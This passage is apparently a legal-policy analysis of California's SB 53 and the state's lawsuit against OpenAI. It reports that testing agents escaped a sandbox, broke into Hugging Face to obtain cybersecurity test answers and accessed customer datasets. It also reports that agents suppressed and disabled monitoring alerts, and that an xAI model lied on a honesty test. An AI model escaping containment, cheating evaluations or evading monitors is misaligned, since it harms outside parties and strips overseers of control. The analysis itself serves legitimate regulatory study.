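The state would have a better claim under SB 53's publication rules. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the transparency report due at release came a week late. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google could argue that no new report was due, because giving a model more time to reason does not substantially modify it. A false statement about which model Google had evaluated might also violate the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the evidence that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro is mostly a high score and a release date, so this case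 is weaker than either case against OpenAI.

A breach by xAI would have been easier to prove, but it happened before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, a week after publishing a rule against deploying models that lie more than half the time on the MASK test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, the state could have compared the model's result with the threshold, and xAI would have had to show that its framework supported an exception. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

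### The Hugging Face intrusion and the lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

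California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that also pressed OpenAI for information.

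California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

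OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has refused to give details of the rest and has answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that claim is accurate, the attorney general would face the same obstacle in enforcing most framework promises, because the proof of a breach is usually in the company's internal records.

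OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed the company's response to the incident, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face intrusion, which supports his point about the industry and might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal. Those disclosures would not help against the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because competitors' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

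The case is at an early stage, with no ruling reported by early December. On 22 November Bonta repeated the accusations in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. SB 53 does not appear in the caption, the introduction to the complaint, or the accounts of the suit by Boone and Xinhua.

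The suit may still use SB 53. In the Glow case, a CalOPPA violation was one of six grounds for a single UCL claim. A breach of SB 53 could likewise be one ground for a UCL claim here without appearing in the caption.

According to Xinhua, the state is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Xinhua does not list SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million, so the state seems not to be seeking penalties under that act. It could still be citing SB 53 in support of its UCL claim.

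The older laws make the case easier to prove. The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, and the deception claim can cover blog posts and other public statements as well as a framework. But the penalty is small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, so the court orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

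### Why the intrusion fell outside the reporting rules

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily. Politico reported that it fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and it defines four kinds:

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Does the Hugging Face intrusion fit? |
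|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, causing death or injury | No; nobody has reported a death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No; the known harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported a death or injury |
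| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills, not trying to get them to deceive the company. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. Hiding the escape from a monitor would be deception, but breaking through a technical barrier might not be. The state could more easily argue that the intrusion showed an increased risk of catastrophe, since hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company without OpenAI noticing.

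Politico's reported conclusion is therefore clearly right for three of the four kinds and debatable for the fourth. A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company had 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

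The narrow definition also means that OpenAI may not have had to report most of the other incidents to the state. An agent breaking into a database usually doesn't meet the definition if nobody is injured, no matter how often it happens.

### Whether the comply-with clause could still apply

A developer can violate the comply-with clause without causing a critical safety incident, because the clause covers any departure from the developer's own framework. The state would still have to find a promise in OpenAI's framework that applies to what happened in July.

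A framework must cover a developer's internal use of its models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. But the act doesn't define internal use, and OpenAI could argue that testing a model is not using it. The act treats evaluation separately elsewhere, since giving outsiders a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The state could reply that the framework must address models that circumvent oversight, and that this is most likely to happen in settings such as tests.

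Even if the state won that argument, it would have little to enforce. OpenAI ties most of its firm promises to releasing a model and doesn't specifically commit to monitoring agents inside the company. Its promise of "appropriate" mitigations is normally almost impossible to enforce, but the July incident would be an unusually good test, because it is hard to call mitigations appropriate when they failed more than 80 times and did not alert OpenAI to an attack lasting more than two days. OpenAI could answer that the framework covers only catastrophic risks and that none of the known incidents came close to causing a catastrophe.

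OpenAI might also point to other companies' practices. Johnson reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If "appropriate" means normal for the industry, widespread weak precautions would help its defense.

The alleged breach of "internal policies" doesn't automatically violate the clause either, because SB 53 makes only the published framework binding. If an internal manual required an engineer to watch every test and nobody did, OpenAI would violate SB 53 only if its framework contained the same promise or a promise to follow the manual. A company with a loose framework can therefore have strict internal rules that the clause doesn't cover.

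The timing of the breakouts could help the state. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the July attack. If any did so before OpenAI published its new framework in May, the Preparedness Framework was probably still binding at the time. It calls for more specific safeguards than the new one, including those at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The state would still need to show that the escaped agents ran on models whose abilities triggered those safeguards.

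SB 53's ban on misleading statements may fit the allegations better than its requirement that companies comply with their own frameworks. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it closely controlled and monitored its tests when it did not. If those statements concerned how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, and were materially false or misleading, they would violate SB 53 regardless of what the framework promised. OpenAI could rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the warnings it allegedly ignored would be important evidence. The UCL covers much the same deception without requiring a connection to catastrophic risk, which may explain why the state chose it.

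### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to prevent models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

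The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents got past the platform's security and accessed customer datasets. It would probably not cover every incident in the state's complaint. For example, the state alleges that escaped agents misused other organizations' computing resources, which can happen without exposing anything confidential. It also alleges that agents took over critical systems inside OpenAI, but the proposed definition covers only attacks on outsiders.

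A duty to monitor models in training would differ from most of SB 53 because the legislature would set it. OpenAI could not avoid it by writing a vaguer framework. The law would still need to specify how closely a developer must monitor its models and whether it must report what it finds, or companies would again decide most of this themselves.

OpenAI (2025) took a very different position a year earlier, in August 2025, when it urged California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The July intrusion gave the company an obvious reason to change its mind. It may also prefer a narrow amendment it helped write to a broader one that legislators might draft after the lawsuit.

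Gallagher suggests a more ambitious change, based on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes that developers must achieve, and competing private bodies licensed by the government would work out the technical methods. For example, a legislature could require that models under test never gain unauthorized access to outside systems. That would set a minimum level of protection without requiring officials to design the test environment. Someone would still have to keep the private bodies from competing for customers by being lenient.

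California's legislators had ten days to act on OpenAI's request before their 31 August deadline for passing bills. They do not seem to have passed any amendment to SB 53 by then, and the new legislature does not convene until 7 December 2026.
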